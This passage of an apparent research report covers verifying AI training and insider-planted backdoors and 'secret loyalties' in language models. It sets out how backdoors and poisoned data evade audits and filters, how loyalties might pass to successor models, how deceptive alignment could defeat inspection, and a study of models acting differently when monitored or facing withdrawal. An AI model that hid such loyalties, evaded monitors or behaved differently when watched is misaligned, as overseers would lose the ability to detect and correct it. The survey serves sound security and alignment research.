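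Step 5 is simple if the bank receives the model as a file, because it can compute the fingerprint itself. If the bank only sends queries over the internet, Snoogle could prove one model and run another, so each answer also needs evidence that it came from the proven model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists systems that prove individual answers. One takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a 2,048-token prompt correctly, while a vendor reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion. Secure hardware can also connect answers to the proven model. In *Laminator* (2024), the processor signs statements that tie a model to its training data and its answers. If Snoogle fine-tunes or compresses the model after the proof, that change needs its own proof.

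### Who chooses the random numbers

Snoogle could plant the random Fourier backdoor by tampering with the random numbers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies.

In the simplest approach, the bank draws the numbers and sends them to Snoogle. This protects the bank, but not other people who rely on the model. The bank could draw the striped vectors itself and keep the key, so its customers would have to trust the bank instead of Snoogle.

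Alternatively, Snoogle can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly. A bare list does not reveal where it came from, so Snoogle has to follow a procedure that leaves it little choice. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the training examples d₁, …, dₐ and a 32-bit number t that the trainer picks:

seed = H(H(d₁), …, H(dₐ), t),

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Public generators then turn the seed into the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed.

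Snoogle can still try about 4.3 billion seeds by varying the number t, and more by making trivial edits to the data. This would not help it plant the random Fourier backdoor. A random vector's inner product with a key chosen in advance is within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2 per cent of the time, so the probability that this holds for all of a thousand random vectors is about 10^−1699. But if one seed in a million has a useful property by chance, and Snoogle can recognise that property without training the model, it can keep trying seeds until it finds one that has it.

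Coin flipping, which Manuel Blum introduced in 1981, removes these extra attempts because neither party controls the result. With a seed of four bits, it could go like this:

1. Snoogle picks 1011 and sends the bank a commitment to it.
2. The bank picks 0110 and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle opens its commitment. Both parties compare the strings bit by bit and write 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives the seed 1101.

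Snoogle chose its string before seeing the bank's, and the bank chose without being able to read Snoogle's, so the seed is random if at least one of them chose at random. In practice the strings would have perhaps 256 bits, and Snoogle would add random padding before hashing its string so that the bank could not guess it. Snoogle learns the seed first and could refuse to open its commitment if it disliked the result, so the bank must treat a refusal as a failed proof. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a version with several servers, which works if at least one is honest. A regulator or customer group that trusted neither party could run one of the servers.

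### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Proving that a training run was done correctly is much harder than proving the same of one answer. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, training takes a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. For the largest models with proved training steps, the proofs therefore cover only a limited kind of training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, proves steps of low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices.

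Proving one training step took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and one training example per step. That is about a thousand times as long as running the step. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, but verification took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues, who include one of zkLoRA's developers, measured 327 seconds for a step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of input. At 250 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would occupy a GPU for 29 days.

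*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a model of unstated size. Its method combines the proofs for a whole run into a file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second.

The zkLoRA protocol takes the randomly initialised matrices and the frozen weights as given and proves only the calculations that follow, so it does not rule out tampering with the initial randomness. If Snoogle had hidden a backdoor in the frozen weights, the fine-tuning proof would be valid and the backdoor might still work.

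Proving the full training of a large language model in this way is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the overhead prohibitive and notes that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes for each training iteration of a far smaller image classifier. Although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, zkLLMPoT proves only how a finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the model's score on it. This order prevents the developer from tailoring the model to the test, but a model backdoored with rare triggers would score practically the same as a clean one.

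These systems also certify a rounded version of the computation, because they work with whole numbers modulo a prime. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient interactive proofs in which both the prover and the verifier may round their numbers. For a claimed output y and an exact result C(x), the verifier accepts an honest prover if the difference |y − C(x)| is at most Δ₀, and rejects with high probability if the difference exceeds a larger threshold Δ. The result is theoretical and cannot yet be used to prove a training run. Any tolerance also leaves room for tampering. Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights could be enough to insert a backdoor.

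### Repeating the computation

An auditor could avoid cryptographic proofs by rerunning the training and comparing the results. But computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 is 0, because 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 is 1. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different GPU models add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that results can vary even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently. An auditor who gets different weights therefore cannot immediately conclude that the developer cheated.

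Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical weights on three types of GPU for models of up to 117 million parameters. Their trainer computes at higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results and tells the auditor which way it rounded the doubtful cases. *Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of every operation, which added about 60 per cent to the running time of a language model with a billion parameters. If two trainers report different results, a referee finds the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation in that step where their results differ, and repeats only that operation. This works if at least one of the trainers is honest.

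The company Gensyn used the same software for a much larger run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. On the same 48 GPUs, standard software would have been about five times as fast, or nearly seven times if the time spent hashing is included, and could have finished in about four days. If a zero-knowledge proof took a thousand times as long as that, it would take 11 years on the same GPUs.

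Spot checks cannot rule out a backdoor. If the developer had tampered with one of the run's 80,957 steps, an auditor who replayed 1,000 at random would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to cover the whole run between them, which means repeating all the work at least once.

Exact repetition may also be possible for much larger models. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure. But determinism only ensures the same result on the same machines, so an auditor might need the same hardware. The auditor would also need the data and weights, which zero-knowledge proofs keep secret.

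### Traces of the declared data

Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper test, which uses the tendency of models to fit recent training examples unusually well. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

This number tends to jump just after the model has trained on d. If a developer claims to have used certain data between two checkpoints and the jump is missing, the claim is probably false. Testing 1 per cent of the examples takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. On a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the test caught developers who joined records of two different runs or skipped some of the declared data.

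The auditor can only test examples that the developer has disclosed, so Choi and colleagues also retrain suspicious segments. They acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions of data or inserted backdoors. Donaghy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and co-authors that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded there at launch, so a remote party can check what is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent systems extend this protection to GPUs and the connections between them.

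The launch signature covers the software but not the training data, which is usually too large for protected memory. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) therefore hash each record when the protected software reads it, and combine the hashes so that the order of the records does not affect the result. They report less than 11 per cent overhead for common operations on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They measure this against other confidential computing in the same environment, so the overhead compared with ordinary training may be higher.

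Many older GPUs have no such protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave on an ordinary processor to check their work. The enclave holds the random numbers and the current weights, and repeats a random sample of the GPUs' calculations. This adds 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the time for training language models, whereas training entirely inside the enclave takes 8 to 9.2 times as long. The method is meant to prove that the trainer added the noise it promised, which protects people's data. Ge and colleagues tolerate fewer than 50 tampered steps, because in their tests so few steps barely improved the model's accuracy and leaked no measurable extra information. They did not test planting a backdoor, for which a few steps might be enough.

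Physical access is a greater weakness. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue placed a device between a processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. They could then run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's checks. Intel (2025) responded that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. Snoogle has physical access to its own computers, so the bank should give more weight to an attestation from a data centre that Snoogle cannot enter.

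| Method | Largest case | Cost | What the bank must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training steps | 13 billion parameters, training only small added matrices | About 1,000 times the step itself | The frozen weights and the initial randomness, unless proved separately |
| Exact repetition | 1.61 billion parameters, full pretraining | 5 to 7 times ordinary training, plus the audit | That honest auditors cover every step |
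| Tests for declared data | 124 million parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | That nobody added a little undeclared data |
| Secure hardware | Language models on H100 GPUs | Less than 11%, perhaps on top of the cost of confidential computing | The chip makers and everyone with physical access |

### Trained as declared

If the evidence covers every step and neither party controlled the seed, the bank knows that the declared code produced these weights from the declared data. Snoogle cannot have edited the weights afterwards, added undeclared examples or chosen the random numbers to fit a key. Any influence it had on the model must have come through the data and code it declared.

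Snoogle could still have poisoned the data and declared the poisoned version honestly. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank sees only a fingerprint of the data, so it cannot look for suspicious examples. With public data, as in OPEN-1B, auditors would have the poisoned examples but might have to find a few documents among 400 billion tokens. Kaneko's theorem implies that Snoogle cannot use labels alone to install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check, but it could still install a simpler one.

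The code can be harmful as well. If the declared program ended by writing a signature check into the weights, a proof would confirm that Snoogle had run that step correctly, so somebody has to read and understand the program. Even a recipe written in good faith may have bad effects, for instance if it rewards pleasing users more than telling the truth.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider the client's lack of expertise a more serious limitation than the computation the proofs require. Verified training suits a client who knows exactly what to run and lacks only the computing power. But the bank hired Snoogle partly because it does not know which data to use or how to set up the training. If Snoogle makes those choices, the proof shows only that Snoogle followed its own instructions.

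Using a published recipe still requires judgement. The OPEN-1B team adapted one, but around step 2,000 the gradients in the model's first block grew out of control, and the team had to redesign how the model rounded its weights. A bank that could not evaluate such a change could not tell whether it was a repair or sabotage.

Verified training also offers no protection against a model that becomes deceptive under honest training. The proof would still be valid, because it covers how the weights were produced, not how the model will behave. There would be no tampered step or backdoor key to find. Checkpoints from an auditable run could help researchers trace when a deceptive behaviour first appeared, but only after they had discovered the behaviour.

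## Insiders and secret loyalties

Snoogle has so far stood for a whole company, but the attacker may be one person in an otherwise honest company. An engineer, a foreign agent on the staff or a chief executive might want a model that serves them while everyone else believes it serves its users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls this a secret loyalty. A model has one if somebody has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without telling the people who operate, audit or use it.

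The definition of a secret loyalty requires intent. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, though users might have seen much the same behaviour if it had been intended.

### Breadth of activation and breadth of action

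Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties by what activates them and how the model then acts, which the research organisation Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation can depend on a narrow trigger that the attacker defined, or on the model's own continuous reading of the situation. The action can be fixed in advance, or the model can choose whatever it thinks will help the principal.

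| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A classifier approves any loan application with a valid signature | A password makes the bank's assistant work for Snoogle's owner as it sees fit |
| **Any suitable situation** | The assistant recommends Snoogle's software whenever software comes up | The assistant looks for ways to help Snoogle's owner in every task |

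A fixed-trigger backdoor belongs in the top left corner and a general loyalty in the bottom right. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a general loyalty requires much more of the model. The model must know who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge the risk of getting caught.

### Who might plant one, and how likely it is

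Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely culprits, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Its main concern is that secretly loyal AI systems could spread through a government and its armed forces and then carry out a coup. The report concedes that planting a loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025 because it would have taken so much technical effort. Automation could remove this obstacle, since an executive could order AI systems to do the work, and each loyal generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.

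In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank nation-states as the most likely attackers and call insiders moderately likely, since employees risk prosecution. The two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers have less authority, but they handle the training data and weights directly and attract less attention. Ordinary criminals are unlikely attackers, because stealing a model or holding data to ransom pays better.

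The known insider cases mostly involve infiltration and theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs in the United States, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes the case closest to a planted backdoor, in which an intern sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code, according to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters. None of these people is known to have planted a secret loyalty in a model. But according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

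In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". The estimate covers every route to a coup, including a president openly commanding loyal military systems. Davidson thought some of the conditions were fairly likely, such as a few companies controlling the most powerful AI. He was less sure that an executive would do something so egregious, or that the plan would work technically. Two steps at 40 per cent each would give 16 per cent, which he described as roughly in the range of 10. He said the figure should perhaps be higher, since a company and a head of state could each attempt a coup. Another podcast episode, the Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives his estimate as 10 per cent over 30 years.

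Davidson also gives a reason to doubt that a secret loyalty could bring down a government. Armed forces are likely to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general model, and their own reviewers would look for flaws, so a loyalty planted in a company's main model might never reach the weapons. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for a principal. These doubts apply to the most ambitious secret loyalties. A model needs no access to weapons and little strategic skill to approve certain loans or leave certain bugs in code.

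*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also raises the objection that researchers have already spent a decade on AI systems with hidden goals. A secret loyalty differs from other hidden goals because somebody had to plant it. That person had a motive, needed access and may have left evidence outside the model.

### What an insider can change

The theorems on backdoors make different assumptions about what the attacker controls, so the relevant one depends on the insider's job.

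| What the insider controls | What the theory implies | What could expose the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | White-box undetectable backdoors are possible in some simple networks | Several parties drawing the seed together |
| Labels in the training data | Labels can install only trigger rules that the model can learn from examples | Records of where each example came from |
| Training code | The code can write a signature check into the weights | A reviewer who understands the code |
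| Final weights | The same check is possible without any change to the training code | A fingerprint of the weights taken when training ended |
| Audit tools | No guarantee survives, because every theorem assumes an honest inspector | A separate audit that the insider cannot reach |

Tampering with the seed is the hardest attack to detect, but no proof covers it for an ordinarily trained language model. An insider at an AI company would therefore be more likely to tamper with the data, the code or the finished weights.

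Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data as the main danger. They consider direct changes to the weights easier to spot, because setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern and adding noise makes the model measurably worse. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on a method called Lazarus that plants a backdoor through small changes to a finished model, without retraining. The agent executes the attacker's command when a specific trigger appears. Even a small change alters a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so the company could detect an insider's use of this method by comparing the model's current fingerprint with the recorded one, provided that it recorded the right fingerprint and the insider cannot replace the record.

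Controlling the audit may help an insider plant a secret loyalty more than controlling the training would. Davidson told AXRP that the staff who shape a model's personality and goals late in training would be best placed to insert a loyalty, and that they would ideally collude with the team that tests for hidden goals. If they can read the testers' code, they can teach the model to pass without colluding. He therefore recommends keeping the two teams' work separate.

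Keeping the detection tests secret would, in theory, be useless against an undetectable backdoor, which evades even detectors the attacker doesn't know about. But an insider who plants a cruder backdoor needs to know the tests to evade them, so secrecy could determine whether the insider is caught.

### Who sends the trigger

A signature backdoor does nothing until the model receives an input signed with the key. An insider at a company with a public chatbot can open an account and send one. If the model runs on a closed military network, the insider needs an accomplice there or some other way to deliver the signed input.

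Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Davidson, considers a password that someone introduces once and that each copy of the model passes on to other copies after seeing it. Anyone who found a plain password in a log could use it too. A signature would prevent this because it is valid for only one message, but for the same reason it could not spread from copy to copy. The attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that nobody can copy and one that spreads without the key holder's help.

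Cryptography can hide any loyalty that has a narrow trigger, no matter how much freedom the model has once triggered. For example, in the obfuscated language model of Kalavasis and colleagues, the malicious model behind the password could follow a fixed script or act freely in the principal's interests. In either case, a tester without the password would see only the honest model's outputs.

A secret loyalty that affects ordinary conversations does not depend on anyone sending a trigger, but the proofs of undetectability do not cover it, because they require the altered model to behave like an honest one on every input that a tester could find. If an assistant favours its principal in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000, a tester who holds 30,000 such conversations has about a 95 per cent chance of encountering at least one example. If users hold a billion conversations a day, the assistant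 favours its principal 100,000 times a day.

A tester could see an example of secret loyalty and not recognise it, because one piece of bad advice that happens to help Snoogle's owner looks like an ordinary mistake. The tester would have to compare many answers in which only the beneficiary changes. The model might also hold back when it suspects a test. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a model that holds back must still weigh opportunities and risks. An auditor who can read its reasoning or its internal activity might notice this even if the model never acts on its loyalty.

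### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built and tested models whose loyalty lies between a fixed trigger and a general goal. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, for instance through sabotage or political violence. In other conversations they behaved like normal assistants.

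The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of 200 test conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through queries alone, giving the auditor different amounts of information:

| Level | What the auditor knows |
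|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the principal |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition |
| 5 | Both |

The auditor used five techniques with prepared prompts: asking the model about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private notes, removing the usual chat format, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well. The auditor collected 30 responses per technique for each model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, no technique exposed the loyalty in any model. At level 4, the highest rate came from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which exposed the loyalty in 5 of 30 responses (17 per cent).

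Longer conversations did not reveal the loyalty any better. Petri, an automated auditing agent, carried out 20 audits of each model at each level, and up to level 4 its scores barely distinguished the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger saw the loyalty in 40 to 50 per cent of the loyal models' audits, but the smallest original model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its audits. Even an auditor who knows exactly what to look for must therefore compare the suspect model with a clean one.

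In a January 2026 Forethought note, Davidson wrote that black-box audits at that time "could probably catch a secret loyalty". The experiment is evidence against this for narrow loyalties. It is weaker evidence about general loyalties, which should show up in more conversations, and about auditors who can collect more responses. At each level, an auditor got only 150 responses from each model with the prepared prompts, so a technique that works once in a thousand attempts would probably have found nothing. Lamerton and Roger also did not examine the weights, and they suggest that methods that do might succeed. Their result is therefore more worrying for a customer who can only send queries than for the company that holds the model.

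### Finding the poisoned examples

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data in which 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The loyalty appeared in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent of the test conversations respectively, so diluting the poisoned examples with harmless data had no clear effect. However, all three models were trained on roughly the same number of poisoned examples, about 48,000 counting repeats, so the experiment does not show that a handful would have been enough to instil the loyalty.

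The training data gave the loyalty away more readily than the models did. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are too small for reliable percentages, but they show why the method becomes harder to use as poisoned conversations get rarer. In each mixture the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent. If one conversation in a million were poisoned, the same rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms for every poisoned conversation.

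Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. In one experiment, 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens in all, were enough to plant a simple backdoor. To get that much past the filter, an attacker would have to submit about 287 million tokens. This is less than three in every million tokens of a 100-trillion-token training set.

A secret loyalty probably takes more data to train than a simple backdoor, which gives the filter more chances to catch it. Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor for comparison, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 per cent.

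Poisoned examples may also look innocent. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and co-authors published in 2026. They gave a model a preference for the United Kingdom, collected its answers to unrelated questions and removed every visible reference to the country. Other models trained on these answers still developed a stronger preference for the United Kingdom. A monitor could not filter out the attack even with exact information about how it worked. But naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country is much less demanding than scheming for its government, and nobody has shown that innocent-looking data can train a model to scheme in this way.

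### Searching by suspect

People who think the threat is tractable point out that a secret loyalty must have a beneficiary. A trigger could be almost any string, but only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals could plausibly arrange for a model to serve them. Auditors can check whether a model favours each of these in turn, starting with those who had the means to tamper with it.

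The experiment gives a rough idea of how much questioning an audit would take. When the auditor named the right politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 3 of 30 responses from the smallest model, 5 of 30 from the middle one and 3 of 30 from the largest. Asking 30 questions about each of 1,000 suspects takes only 30,000 questions. The models trained on diluted data were harder to expose. Across 150 responses per model, all five techniques together succeeded once on each of two models and never on the third.

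Lamerton and Roger propose testing every combination of principal and activation condition, but note that the number of audits grows quickly. With 1,000 of each and 20 automated audits per combination, the auditor would need 20 million audits. Even that would fail to detect a loyalty behind a signature trigger, because the model would treat its secret principal like anyone else until it received a signed message.

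*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* identifies another weak point in the most dangerous scenarios. Today's models will probably be obsolete by the time AI systems have enough power to serve a principal on a large scale, so a loyalty must pass to their successors. A model has to influence the next model's training data, code or weights to pass it on. A company can monitor these much more closely than every answer the model gives, but the monitoring fails if the monitor is a model with the same loyalty.

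### Guarding the training process

Organisational defences serve the same purpose as cryptographic proofs of training, but they rely on trustworthy people instead of mathematics.

Davidson's Forethought note describes three levels of protection. At the strongest, a company audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. At the middle level, it does everything except record the data. At the weakest, it only audits its models, and Davidson suspected in January 2026 that leading companies were at this level. An insider at such a company could train a loyal copy of the model separately and swap it for the one that had passed the audit, without needing poisoned data or cryptography.

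The cheapest remedy is a fingerprint of the model's weights, which the company computes as soon as training ends, stores in several places and regularly compares with the fingerprint of the model in use. This doesn't work during training, when the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at each step but expect storage to be a problem. At two bytes per weight, a snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes, so 100,000 steps would fill 200 petabytes.

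For training data, they recommend recording the source and date of every web page, and which model wrote each synthetic example. They also recommend logging every change to a dataset and keeping the originals in storage that nobody can overwrite. These records make it harder to add undeclared data, although they do not reveal which examples are poisoned. If a secret loyalty is discovered later, the records also help investigators find out who put it there, which may deter insiders from trying.

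Two-person control requires a second employee to approve any change to the data, the code or the deployed model. It stops a lone engineer if the second person understands what they are approving, but not two colluding employees or a manager whose subordinates approve whatever they are asked to. It could also fail if an AI model writes the training code and a copy of the same model reviews it, because both copies could have the same secret loyalty. The Forethought report on coups therefore recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development even when AI systems could do all the work.

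Splitting up the work also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne warn that if only a few people understand the data filters, the filters may get worse and those people may become more powerful. Many of the other measures slow researchers down, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them and an executive a plausible excuse for dropping them.

Outside auditors are harder for an executive to control. The Forethought report says they should have access to the model's internals, training data, code and change history, because a loyalty may be much easier to find there than in the model's behaviour. The scope of the audit matters too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training systems and stored weights exposed. Auditors may not know about models that the company uses only internally, which are the most likely to help train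 the next generation.

A determined chief executive could still remove many of these protections. The Forethought report argues that the protections would help anyway, because some people would seize power only if it were easy, and because dismantling an established safeguard attracts attention. Governments can also write safeguards into their contracts that the company cannot drop on its own. Banerjee and Aarne add that a government can buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. An insider at one company is unlikely to control competitors' models, so if a model secretly loyal to that insider gave bad advice, the other models' disagreement could expose it. This works only while several companies have models of similar ability, since a much weaker model may be unable to tell whether the strongest one is giving bad advice.

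## Whether the theorems apply to a model nobody tampered with

Somebody has to plant a secret loyalty, but ordinary training could produce a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only because it reasons that it is in training. The cryptographic theorems reach this case through an argument by analogy:

1. No efficient inspection can tell certain backdoored models from clean ones.
2. A deceptively aligned model stands to a robustly aligned one as a backdoored model stands to a clean one.
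3. Therefore, no efficient inspection can certify that a model is not deceptive.

A robustly aligned model is one that continues to behave well outside training. ARC draws the analogy as follows:

| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | A cue that training is over |
| Attacker | The training process |

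Treating the training process as an attacker creates a difficulty, which ARC acknowledges. An attacker who can do anything will always win, but any particular limit on the attacker may be a poor description of what training does. With this reservation, ARC draws four conclusions:

- Under worst-case assumptions, static detection of deceptive alignment is computationally infeasible.
- In practice, regularisation may make it possible to recognise the cue at run time or to remove the deception. Regularisation here means replacing a model with a similar but more ordinary one, as relearning does.
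- Under worst-case assumptions, run-time detection is computationally infeasible too.
- Information about how the model was trained could perhaps make run-time detection feasible even then.

### Two outcomes of one procedure

The theorems on undetectable backdoors compare models produced by two procedures, Train and Backdoor. Deceptive alignment involves only one procedure. Suppose one training run in a hundred ends in a deceptive model and the rest end in robustly aligned ones. Whether an efficient inspector could pick out the deceptive models depends on how their weights differ from the others', and nobody has a mathematical description of either group. The theorems prove that some pairs of distributions are computationally indistinguishable, but they don't prove this for the deceptive and aligned models.

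The gap matters more to some inspectors than to others. A bank that accepts models from anyone needs a test that works on every model it might receive, including Snoogle's. White-box undetectable backdoors rule out such a test wherever they exist. A developer who ran the training, or a customer with a proof that it was honest, only needs a test that works on honestly trained models. The theorems leave open whether such an efficient test exists.

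### Gradient descent is not a cryptographer

Gradient descent seems unlikely to build a signature check, because it works by small improvements and a half-finished check would do nothing useful. Even if it did build one, nobody would hold the signing key. ARC agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit used to prove that run-time detection can fail. Kaneko's theorem supports the same conclusion, since it implies that labelled examples cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

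However, a deceptive model would not have to learn its cue from labelled examples. It could use its general knowledge to work out whether training was over. It could even wait for evidence that testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a large number that nobody has yet factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, and its weights would contain no secret for an inspector to find. Even testers who understood the rule could not produce an input that satisfied it.

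ARC's reply to the objection is that trained networks are already obscure. Despite years of work on interpretability, people understand little of how they compute their answers, so a network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. This is a good reason to doubt that today's inspections would find deception, but it does not show that finding it is infeasible. A trained network is only known to resist the methods people have tried, whereas an obfuscated circuit resists every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has invented, if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

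### A cue that nobody draws at random

At first sight, relearning and voting should work well against deceptive alignment. Suppose a developer trains a model on a billion examples. If deceptive and aligned behaviour differed on one input in a million, the model would misbehave about a thousand times during training, and training would correct it. ARC concludes that deception can survive only if the two behaviours differ very rarely, which is when relearning works best.

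But the bound that Christiano and colleagues proved for relearning assumes a randomly drawn trigger. A deceptive model would respond to a cue it had reasoned about, probably in a situation unlike the relearner's examples. Relearning also trains a new model on the first one's answers, and if training on ordinary inputs produced a deceptive model once, it could do so again. Both models would then misbehave on the same cue, so comparing them would not expose the deception. ARC has a similar worry about other forms of regularisation. These favour general strategies over special cases, and reasoning about how to achieve a goal may be a very general strategy.

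Relearning does detect planted behaviours. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then looked for new prompts on which the two models' activations still differed. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Compared with its average on ordinary prompts, the difference was about 204 standard deviations higher on prompts that triggered this behaviour and 3.7 standard deviations higher on related prompts that did not.

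An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have prompts that point to the topic but not to the exact trigger. The method also relies on the public model being clean. If both models had become deceptive in the same way, their activations might match on the cue too.

### What the developer can see

A developer can observe the entire training process, whereas Snoogle's customers receive only the result. ARC compares observing training to having the secret key in the proof for circuits, which would make the trigger easy to detect. The comparison gives some hope, but a key is a short string with a known use, and nobody knows which part of a training record would expose deceptive reasoning or how to extract it.

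ARC suggests studying a new version of the game in which the defender receives a record of the attacker's computation. In other versions, the attacker would have limited computing power, or the original function would have to come from training on a dataset. The attacker could also choose the trigger, as long as it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Each version replaces the random trigger with a restriction that might describe training better.

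*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports conditional behaviour that grew during training even though the model was shown no examples of it. The researchers first gave Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, traits that they thought ordinary training could produce: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, on tasks where a company rule conflicted with the user's interests.

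In one task, the model sold subscriptions. Its sales playbook required it to recommend the expensive plan, although the free one always suited the customer. The playbook also included a warning that the company might withdraw the model if a review found that it had broken the rules. A file in the model's working environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session, and every training session was monitored.

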